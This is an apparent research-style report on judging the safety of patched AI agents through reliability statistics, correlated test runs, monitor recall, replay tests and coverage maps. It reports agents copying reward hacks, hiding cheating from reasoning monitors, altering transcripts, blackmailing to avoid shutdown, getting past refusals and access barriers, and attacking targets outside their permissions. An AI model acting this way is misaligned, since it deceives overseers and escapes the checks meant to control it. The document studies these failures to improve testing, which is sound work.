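For the most serious failures, even a good prior may not shorten the test to a practical length. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

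Butler and Finelli found one exception, software that acts rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. If it receives one a month, testing takes 16 days. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and testers have to check whether every answer is right. AI agents have the same problem. A company can run thousands of copies at once, but a single task may take hours, and a person may need even longer to decide whether the agent did anything dangerous.

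Such strict targets have a practical basis. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They examined testing, statistical models of repair, analysis of a system's structure, and evidence of good engineering practice. Combining these raised the level of reliability that an assessor could justify, but not enough to meet such targets. *CUBICS* (2026) still describes mileage alone as an impractical way to show that a driverless car's catastrophic failures are rare enough.

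A developer also can't safely multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses one such action in 10,000. The combined rate is 1 in 100 million only if the monitor misses this particular model's catastrophic actions no more often than that. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish by experiment that safeguards fail independently when failure rates are very low. Showing that two safeguards almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single system fails equally rarely.

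Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the developer followed high-quality practices, and don't require a statistical demonstration for design faults in software. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing, but usually for systems backed by other layers of defence. AI developers can't easily copy the aviation approach because machine learning undermines many of the checks it relies on. A developer worried about a one-in-a-billion catastrophe therefore has a better case for removing the agent's access to whatever could cause it than for trying to prove that the agent would never misuse that access.

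### Predicting reliability from a series of fixes

Developers usually fix a system many times, and the pattern of failures may show whether it is improving. A *reliability growth model* uses the times between successive failures, each followed by a fix, to estimate how reliable the latest version is and how it will improve. If the gaps grow from one day to three and then to nine, the model will predict a longer gap next.

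Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the testers had run the software for 6,380 units of time, and the model's estimate of the average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The software had become more than three times as reliable, but that took almost 12 times as much testing.

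These returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so developers fix them first. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it brings a smaller improvement. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program, whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six successive versions. They assumed that the trend would continue perfectly until the program met the one-in-a-billion flight target. On that assumption, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

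The models are more useful for ordinary targets. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied them to the occasions when a human driver took over during 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They concluded that the models could help plan tests if users checked and corrected the models' predictions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that such predictions can't replace testing, and that each new version of a car's software needs some time on the road.

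The main difficulty for AI is the assumption that fixes work. In most growth models, either every fix is perfect or occasional setbacks average out. Littlewood and Strigini objected that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. To be highly confident that a new version is even as reliable as the last, a developer needs strong evidence that the fix added no new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to get it except by running the software for a long time. Bishop and colleagues think that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate go up and down with no lasting improvement. In that case, a run of lengthening gaps between failures could be luck, and a developer who extrapolated from it would wrongly expect the system to keep improving.

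### Restoring access in stages

If testing can't provide enough exposure, the developer can get more from actual use through a *staged restoration*. The developer lets a few people use the system, watches what happens, and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculated how fast access can responsibly expand. They asked how likely the system is to get through a stated amount of further use without a mishap, rather than trying to establish a failure rate.

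Their simplest method needs a prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. Suppose this is 90%, and the system completes a period of use without a mishap. The method again assumes the worst about the other 10%, which here means a system that had a 69% chance of getting through the period. A much more dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a much safer one would be unlikely to fail soon. Even so, the system has at least a 94% chance of getting through five times as much further use without a mishap.

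The table shows how confident a developer must be beforehand that there is no dangerous fault, depending on how much more use it wants to allow.

| Further use, compared with the clean use so far | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

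A clean record adds a lot to modest prior confidence in the fix when the extension is short, but almost nothing when it is very long. In that case, the developer is relying on what it believed at the start.

Suppose a company is 92% confident that its patched agent has no dangerous fault, and wants to be 95% confident at each step that the next one will pass without a mishap. It gives the agent to 50 staff for four weeks without a mishap. Those 200 user-weeks justify another 1,000, which covers 20 more weeks with the same 50 people but only one week with 1,000 users. If the company expands to 1,000 users and that week also passes without a mishap, the total of 1,200 user-weeks justifies another six weeks at the new size. If the original 92% was right, the chance of any mishap over the whole rollout is at most 8%, however long it lasts.

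Steady expansion also shortens the time the allowance lasts. If a developer adds users at a constant rate, total exposure grows with the square of the time. A record that justifies five times as much further use then covers only about 1.45 times as much further time, so a clean year supports roughly another year and a half. Bishop and colleagues also modelled a sudden fourfold increase in how fast a company adds cars. The period the company could be confident about dropped from 7.2 years to 4.5 and took about three years to recover.

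The calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Bishop and colleagues point out that a record from summer driving can't support a claim about winter. Similarly, careful use by a company's own engineers is weak evidence of what the public will ask an agent to do. If the developer changes the system during the rollout, it also needs a good argument that each change did not make the system less safe.

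It is also doubtful that anyone could be 92% sure that a language model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues thought such confidence might be reasonable for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting, but not for a car on public roads. For complex systems, they suggested claiming only that the failure rate is low enough to add negligible risk over the next stage. This works for short early stages, but less well as use grows, because even an acceptably safe system will eventually fail.

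A single mishap destroys all confidence under this method. This is sensible early on, when a failure would suggest that the prior was badly wrong, and it gives the developer a clear rule for withdrawing the system again. But the people using the system at that stage suffer the consequences of the mistake. A small initial trial exposes fewer users, though OpenAI's GitHub incident showed that the effects can still spread outside the trial.

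These estimates for OpenAI's long-running model again take "several weeks" to mean three to six. If OpenAI had been 50% confident beforehand that no serious fault remained, the record would justify 95% confidence for only another four to eight days at the same level of use. If it had been 92% confident, that period would be 15 to 30 weeks. Given the misses in the replay test, outsiders have little reason to assume the 92% figure.

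## What if test runs influence one another or failures go unseen?

Ten thousand test runs with no recorded failures put the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate at 0.03%, but only if the runs are independent and someone notices every failure. Tests of AI agents often break both conditions, and breaking either one usually makes the agent look safer than it is.

### Runs that share a cause

Suppose a company tests its file agent on 100 tasks and runs each task 100 times. If a task contains a folder name that confuses the agent, many of that task's runs will fail; otherwise, probably none will. The company therefore learns much less from the hundredth run of a task than from the first run of a new one.

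The correlation ρ measures how similar the results of runs in the same group are, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are always the same. To estimate the equivalent number of independent runs, the company divides the total number of runs by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group. With groups of 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 917 independent runs and the upper bound rises to about 0.33%.

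| How the company spends 10,000 clean runs | ρ | Worth in independent runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks, once each | – | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 5,000 tasks, twice each | 0.5 | 6,667 | 0.045% |
| 100 tasks, 100 times each | 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 100 tasks, 100 times each | 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 tasks, 100 times each | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| All runs in a single group | 0.1 | 10 | 26% |

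*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that when ρ is 1, each group counts as one observation. The last row is the most worrying because, by this formula, a single group counts for no more than 1/ρ independent runs, however large it gets. A whole test can be one group if every run shares a server or a system prompt, or if the model recognizes in every run that it is being tested.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calls the design effect a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate. For 100 tasks run 100 times each with ρ = 0.1, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.13%, so the design effect is more cautious. Both methods require a value for ρ, but the correlation only shows when some runs fail. If the patched version passes every run, the company would have to estimate ρ from the old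 version's failures.

Published estimates of the correlation between repeated runs are high for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models up to 64 times on each question. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of problems that take several steps and often need tools, and between about 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. These figures are for correct answers, and rare dangerous actions may cluster more or less. Still, they suggest that 0.1 is optimistic for repeated runs of one task. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using a fixed budget to run more tasks rather than more repeats.

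The developer also has to decide what counts as one run. If an expert tries a hundred prompts on a model, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole session as a single trial. Published results often leave this unclear. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Staff had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half the responses to one of the four prompts were bad. Anthropic didn't publish the total number of bad responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

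### Failures that spread from one agent to another

Agents that can see one another's work may copy one another's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

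Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised another OpenAI model's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

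In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record, 59 still cheated. A developer that relies on a monitor should therefore check whether other agents can still read what the monitor has blocked.

Runs can also be linked without any contact between agents. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. A small edit to a shared prompt could change the failure rate across every run in a test.

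Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings.

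This kind of spread can badly mislead a company that counts each agent as a separate trial. Suppose that one cheat leads 30% of a 256-agent network to cheat, and the company sees no cheating in 39 networks, or nearly 10,000 agents. It can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of agents start cheating on their own. But at that rate, about 7% of networks would contain a first cheat, and about 2% of all agents would end up cheating, roughly 70 times as many as started on their own. The company would do better to treat each network as one trial. It would then need 299 networks without cheating, or more than 76,000 agents, to show with the same confidence that cheating occurs in fewer than 1 network in 100.

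Testing each agent alone would keep the trials independent, but it would measure something like the 7% and miss the 94%. Isolation can also fail, as it did before the Hugging Face intrusion. For agents that will work alone in service, starting each run fresh seems to help. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

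These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could never pass the test, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to copy. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments are good evidence that agents' failures can be linked, but a developer would have to measure how strongly they are linked in its own system.

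### Why clean results can lower confidence

A developer may be unsure whether its runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how much that doubt matters. Their model has two numbers, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. The runs are independent if the two are equal. If the second is higher, failures cluster, with long failure-free stretches between them.

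Suppose an agent fails on 1 task in 1,000 on average, but after each failure there is a 90% chance that the next task fails too. It has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a failure, compared with 5% if failures were independent. The test would have to be about ten times as long to reduce that chance to 5%. In the extreme case, every run has the same outcome as the first, and a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test that allows no failures, however long the test is.

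Salako and Zhao applied the model to a nuclear plant's safety system that was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. They imagined three assessors who were between 60% and 83% confident beforehand that the system met this limit. Each assessor allowed a 5% chance that the results were positively correlated and a 5% chance that they were negatively correlated, with failures more evenly spread than chance would produce. As clean tests accumulated, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. The doubt about positive correlation caused the fall, and they proved that any such doubt, however small, eventually has this effect. The doubt about negative correlation made no visible difference.

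The table shows how this can happen, using a simplified example from Salako and Zhao's second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). The assessor starts out 75% confident that the system fails once in 100,000 demands, and otherwise expects it to fail just over once in 10,000. In the last column, the assessor also gives a 5% chance to the worst combination, a bad system with a test that hardly ever reveals it.

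| Clean tests | Confidence in the system if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

Even the good system should have failed about five times in 500,000 tests. If the tests show no failures, something is probably wrong with them. The test cases may all have been easy, or the program that checks the answers may be missing failures.

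The result depends on the good system having some faults. If the assessor is instead 70% confident that the software is perfect, which may be reasonable for a very simple safety system, clean tests never lower confidence. But if the assessor has a 5% doubt about positive correlation, confidence can't rise above about 93%, however long testing goes on. To reach 99%, the assessor would first have to cut that doubt to about 0.7%.

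Doubt about whether tests are independent can also greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In Salako and Zhao's calculation, after 100,000 clean tests of a system that can't be assumed perfect, the 99% upper bound is about 1 in 21,000 if the tests are independent. If the assessor allows just a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

In their driving example, Salako and Zhao consider whether a driverless car causes no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the US average for human drivers. The assessor starts with some confidence that the car meets a target a hundred times stricter. Because the car relies on machine learning, Salako and Zhao don't allow for the possibility that it is perfect. The assessor's confidence also rises and then falls if there are no fatal accidents. Oddly, a few accidents can eventually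 allow confidence to approach certainty, because they rule out the possibility that the record would be clean however unsafe the car was. Each accident still greatly increases the driving required, and consecutive accidents increase it more. If the assessor believes in positive correlation at least as strongly as in the car meeting the stricter target, a record with a few isolated accidents can never provide any confidence.

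These are worst cases, and few AI developers will run tests long enough to reach the falling part of the curve. But well before that point, more clean runs add very little, and the developer would learn more by checking whether its test can detect a failure. It can plant a failure and see whether anyone notices, rather than wait for a real accident.

### Failures that nobody notices

*Monitor recall*, written d, is the share of real failures that a monitor detects. If an agent fails at rate p, the developer sees failures only at rate dp. After n runs with no detected failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on dp, and so 3/(dn) on p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs with no detected failure with perfect recall, 5,990 with 50% recall, and 29,956 with 10% recall.

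This correction assumes that the monitor has the same chance of catching every failure. A monitor with 50% recall might instead catch every unauthorised deletion and no leaks of private data. It would then miss every leak even if the window were doubled or made longer still.

Developers usually have few real failures to measure recall on. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) calculates that if a monitor catches 88% of 30 known cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 72% to 96%. If recall is only 72%, the 2,995-run window grows to about 4,160. If a developer has only five known incidents and the monitor catches them all, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that recall is above 55%. Showing that recall is above 90% takes 29 known failures, all caught, for the same reason that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10 takes 29 clean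 trials.

Recall is also likely to be higher on known incidents than on new ones. The developer often designs or adjusts the monitor using the known incidents, and these tend to be the more obvious failures because someone noticed them. Suppose an agent has had 100 failures, 40 obvious and 60 subtle, and staff know about all the obvious ones but only five of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches 95% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones would catch 39 of the 45 known cases, or 87%, but only 50 of all 100. A developer relying on the 87% figure would lengthen its window by about 15% when it should have doubled it.

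OpenAI's replay test of its long-running model relied on known incidents, so it did not cover failures that had gone unseen. In one incident, the model openly disclosed what it was doing. A monitor that catches such a model might still miss one that does not disclose its actions.

A patch can also lower a monitor's recall. Vaid cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who added a monitor of a model's written reasoning to its training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in that reasoning. A developer that retrains a model against a monitor therefore can't assume that the monitor's recall is the same as before.

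One reasonable way to get a better estimate is to have people who didn't build the monitor plant failures of many kinds, including kinds that have never occurred. Kaur recommends something similar for tests of dangerous capabilities, a "positive control" in which testers use their method on a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method works on them. The planted failures still have to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure for a failure nobody has seen.

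The other is to check a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed. Vaid did this by having AI readers examine every submission that an automatic detector had flagged and a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which experimental condition each came from. If a company reads 1,000 of its 10,000 unflagged runs and finds no failures, it can conclude that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged runs contain one. This bound depends on the readers' recall instead of the monitor's, and it is ten times weaker than the one the company wanted.

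If a monitor's misses are independent, low recall matters less when failures come in batches, because the monitor has to catch only one failure in the batch. In the test of 100 tasks run 100 times each, with ρ = 0.1, 50% recall would then raise the upper bound only from about 0.33% to 0.36%. But failures in a batch tend to look alike, so a monitor that misses one may miss them all. In that case the bound doubles to about 0.65%, more than 20 times the original 0.03%.

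All these methods rely on an accurate record of what the agent did, but agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong in an altered transcript, so the developer needs a second record that the agent can't change.

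## Does passing tests built from the incident show that the fault is gone?

After an incident, the obvious test is to put the patched system back in the same situation. If the system behaves well, the developer knows that something has changed, but not yet that the fault is gone. The developer may have made the patch with that situation in mind, and the incident may be only one example of a wider fault.

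### What a replay can show

A *replay test* puts the patched system back in the situation where it failed. It is most informative when the old version is tested the same way. If the company's old file agent deletes files in 10 of 50 runs of one job, and the retrained agent deletes files in none of its 50, the retraining almost certainly changed how the agent handles that job.

But the company can't tell from this what the agent learned. It may have learned to ask before deleting anything, or only to leave this particular folder alone. If the company trained the agent on the old incidents, the agent would pass in either case.

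The rebuilt job may also differ from the original. For example, the real folder might have held 40,000 files on a nearly full disk, while the copy holds 200 files on an empty one. If the old agent never fails on the copy, a clean run by the new agent doesn't show that the fault is gone, and the company should drop that job instead of recording a pass. OpenAI had this problem when it replayed its long-running model's failures, because it couldn't rebuild the environments perfectly.

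To find out how far the repair extends, the company needs cases that it didn't use to make the patch.

| Test | Example for the file agent | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The 20 jobs in which it deleted files | Its behaviour changed in those situations |
| Unseen variants | Clean-up jobs with new folders, wording and tools | The change covers other cases of the same fault |
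| Separate audit | Chances to read private mail or cancel a colleague's meeting | The agent respects limits more generally |
| Regression test | Ordinary jobs that the old agent did well | The patch did no damage elsewhere |

Variants are useful only if they weren't used to make the patch. In its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents this as a check on whether the model's resistance carries over to new kinds of attack. If the company looks at the score, adjusts the patch and tests again on the same variants, it has started fitting the patch to them, so it should keep a final set that it uses only once.

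### When the training resembles the test

Anthropic has published a direct comparison of narrow and broad repairs. In 2025 it reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from many developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, describes several attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers scored each version on three *honeypots*, tests that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

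The researchers first trained the model on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the tests.

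The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the training data from roughly 30 million tokens to 85 million.

Their most efficient patch used "difficult advice" data, which was quite different from the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI has no tools and no temptation of its own. 3 million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as the 85 million.

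Judging by the honeypots alone, a developer would have had only cost as a reason to prefer one patch to the other. The patches differed on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a separate audit that looks for many kinds of misconduct. Training on honeypot-like scenarios did not improve the results on this audit, and the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

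A model can pass tests on unseen variants of an incident, as well as replays of it, and still have the fault. The training scenarios resembled the honeypots but weren't copies of them, so the model had to apply what it learned to new cases. It did, but it behaved no better when the temptation was of another kind. Kutasov and colleagues call such a patch risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

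Two of Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots but did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on them. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero and Opus 4.5's was 0%, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because the two models also differ in other ways.

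The original fault seems to have been wider than blackmail. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and the researchers think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. When they gave the AI in the sabotage test a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more. In one experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

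Breadth alone was not enough. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than with no patch. They also used the honeypots to compare many datasets, so the best dataset's score may be partly due to luck. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models, and the audit covers a limited range of misconduct. For a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak, Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem is sensible.

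Later work at Anthropic suggests that this kind of success is hard to repeat. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now puts more of its effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

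However, there is evidence that repairs developed against one set of tests can also work beyond it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise repairs for 10 failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the target model, checked its scores on public safety benchmarks, and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

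So a developer can design a repair to pass a particular test and still produce one that works beyond it. But these failures were well understood and already had public benchmarks, and the agents had to improve their scores on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. After a new kind of incident, a developer may have only a handful of cases and no benchmark.

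### The tests OpenAI built after July

OpenAI based the ExploitGym test on the July intrusion into Hugging Face. It planted a second copy of the flag, the piece of text the agent was trying to obtain, in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. One of the planted targets was an internal package server, as in July. Breaking into it took effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued these targets in more than half of runs, and Astra in none.

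At maximum reasoning effort, Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. In a slightly updated version of the test, Sol attacked the planted targets in 59.6% of runs, and Astra again did so in none.

How much a pass shows depends on what Astra was trained on. On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to say that it had developed the honeypot after the incident and had not built training environments to target the honeypot or reproduce the incident. According to the revision, OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the honeypot tested whether the effect of that training carried over. OpenAI made a stronger statement about two other tests, saying that it built them after Astra's training was complete, so they could not have influenced the training.

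In one of those two tests, a second AI model had just refused an agent's request to run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. In the other, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, and Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but Astra's 19% is still well above zero on a test that, like the other two, concerns an agent's willingness to accept a limit.

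The September revision also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI noted that the honeypot test used only two planted services, in unusually difficult hacking problems. Thousands more runs would provide little evidence about a third kind of target, for the same reason that the hundredth run of one file-agent task provides less evidence than the first run of another.

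A model that passes one test built from the July incident may still fail another. In a second test derived from the incident, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, had also left the honeypot alone in every run, but it followed the board's instructions in 11% of the samples in which it found the board. A developer that replayed only the break-in would have missed this.

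Outside testers found failures in Astra too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number of runs with such attacks fell to 2 of 500.

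The institute's test and OpenAI's honeypot both measure whether an agent stuck on a hard problem will attack something it shouldn't, but the rate was 12% in the institute's test and zero in OpenAI's. The difference might come from the kind of target, the wording or the realism of the simulation. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. The institute didn't know how much this affected Astra's actions. An agent that attacks only what it knows to be fake would be less dangerous than one that attacks real targets 12% of the time.

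A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort good results. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the maximum, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In its own honeypot, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the problem was deliberately impossible. OpenAI suggests treating such results much like results on a test the model had seen in training.

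Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could more easily hide something from a monitor that reads that reasoning. When OpenAI told the models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capitals, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of medium length and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. None of the honeypots would have revealed this change. OpenAI is investigating the cause, and the card does not link it to the training against cheating. But Astra would have passed a regression test that covered only the quality of its work, even though OpenAI had become less able to check that work.

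### Why fixing one error at a time is slow

A developer can respond to each new failure by patching the system and replaying the incident. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from NVIDIA (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), argues that this should not be the main way to maintain a system that meets an open-ended range of situations.

They support the argument with a simple model. Suppose an AI system fails in M situations that its developer hasn't discovered, and each round of use presents one of these situations at random. If the system still fails there, the developer tries to fix the failure and succeeds with probability p. Fixing all M failures takes an average of (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) rounds.

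With 1,000 situations and a 50% chance of success, this comes to about 15,000 rounds. The first successful fix takes two rounds on average, but the last takes 2,000, because by then the system already handles 999 of the 1,000 situations.

Now suppose the 1,000 situations fall into 100 groups of ten, and all ten situations in a group fail for the same reason. A developer who repairs the shared cause fixes all ten at once, including those that nobody has seen. The same formula applies with 100 in place of 1,000. Even if the broader repair works only 25% of the time, the total falls to about 2,100 rounds. Repairing shared causes would take fewer rounds than patching each situation separately as long as the broader repair worked more than about 3.5% of the time.

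The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that every situation is equally common, that no repair ever damages anything else, and that the developer always knows which group a failure belongs to. It also assumes that a successful repair covers the whole group, which developers can't take for granted after the honeypot experiments. The comparison therefore shows how much a broad repair would help, but it doesn't show how often developers achieve one.

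Chang and colleagues' main example is also weaker than it looks. A Tesla hit a parked fire truck in 2023. They infer that the company patched that specific problem but left a broader weakness around stopped public vehicles, which appeared in 2025 near a school bus. They don't have evidence of the patch, and the news report they cite for the 2025 event is about a test with child-sized dummies.

They accept that a quick, specific patch is often right in an emergency. It may also be enough in the long run if the possible errors are few and easy to list, or have little in common. But when failures share causes, the developer needs a way to decide which cases belong together and then test the ones that haven't happened yet.

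### Testing across a map

Yoav Hollander has proposed using coverage-driven verification, a method borrowed from the testing of computer chips and driverless cars. He helped invent the method and is chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells testing software for driverless cars. His proposal in The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026) starts from the incident in which OpenAI's long-running model published its work on GitHub after staff had told it to use only Slack.

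OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, already covered this case. Under it, an explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks instructions in the task's documents, and a model that is unsure should ask before doing something irreversible. Hollander thought it was a warning sign that OpenAI did not mention these rules in its account of the incident.

Hollander then counted the public tests that OpenAI had written for individual clauses of the Model Spec. The general clause on whose instructions take priority had 47 test prompts. The clause on when a user has implicitly given authority to a tool's output, which Hollander considers the one that decides this case, had none. The four clauses on controlling side effects and the two on confirming before an irreversible action also had none. OpenAI says it uses internal evaluations to measure how agents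 behave, so it may have tested these rules without publishing the tests.

A *coverage map* would show such gaps. The developer lists the features of a situation that might matter and tests combinations of them. For the GitHub failure, Hollander suggests the source of the instruction, the type of conflict, whether the action can be reversed, and how far into the run the conflict arises. The developer sets these at random for each test, then records whether the model obeyed the higher authority, pointed out the conflict or did neither. If the model got around a restriction, the developer also records how it did so and whether it said so.

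The invented results below are for a patched agent facing one type of conflict, over where to publish. Each cell gives the number of runs in which the agent did neither of the right things.

| Source of the conflicting instruction | Can the action be reversed? | Early in the run | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own documents | Yes | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| The task's own documents | No | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 900 |
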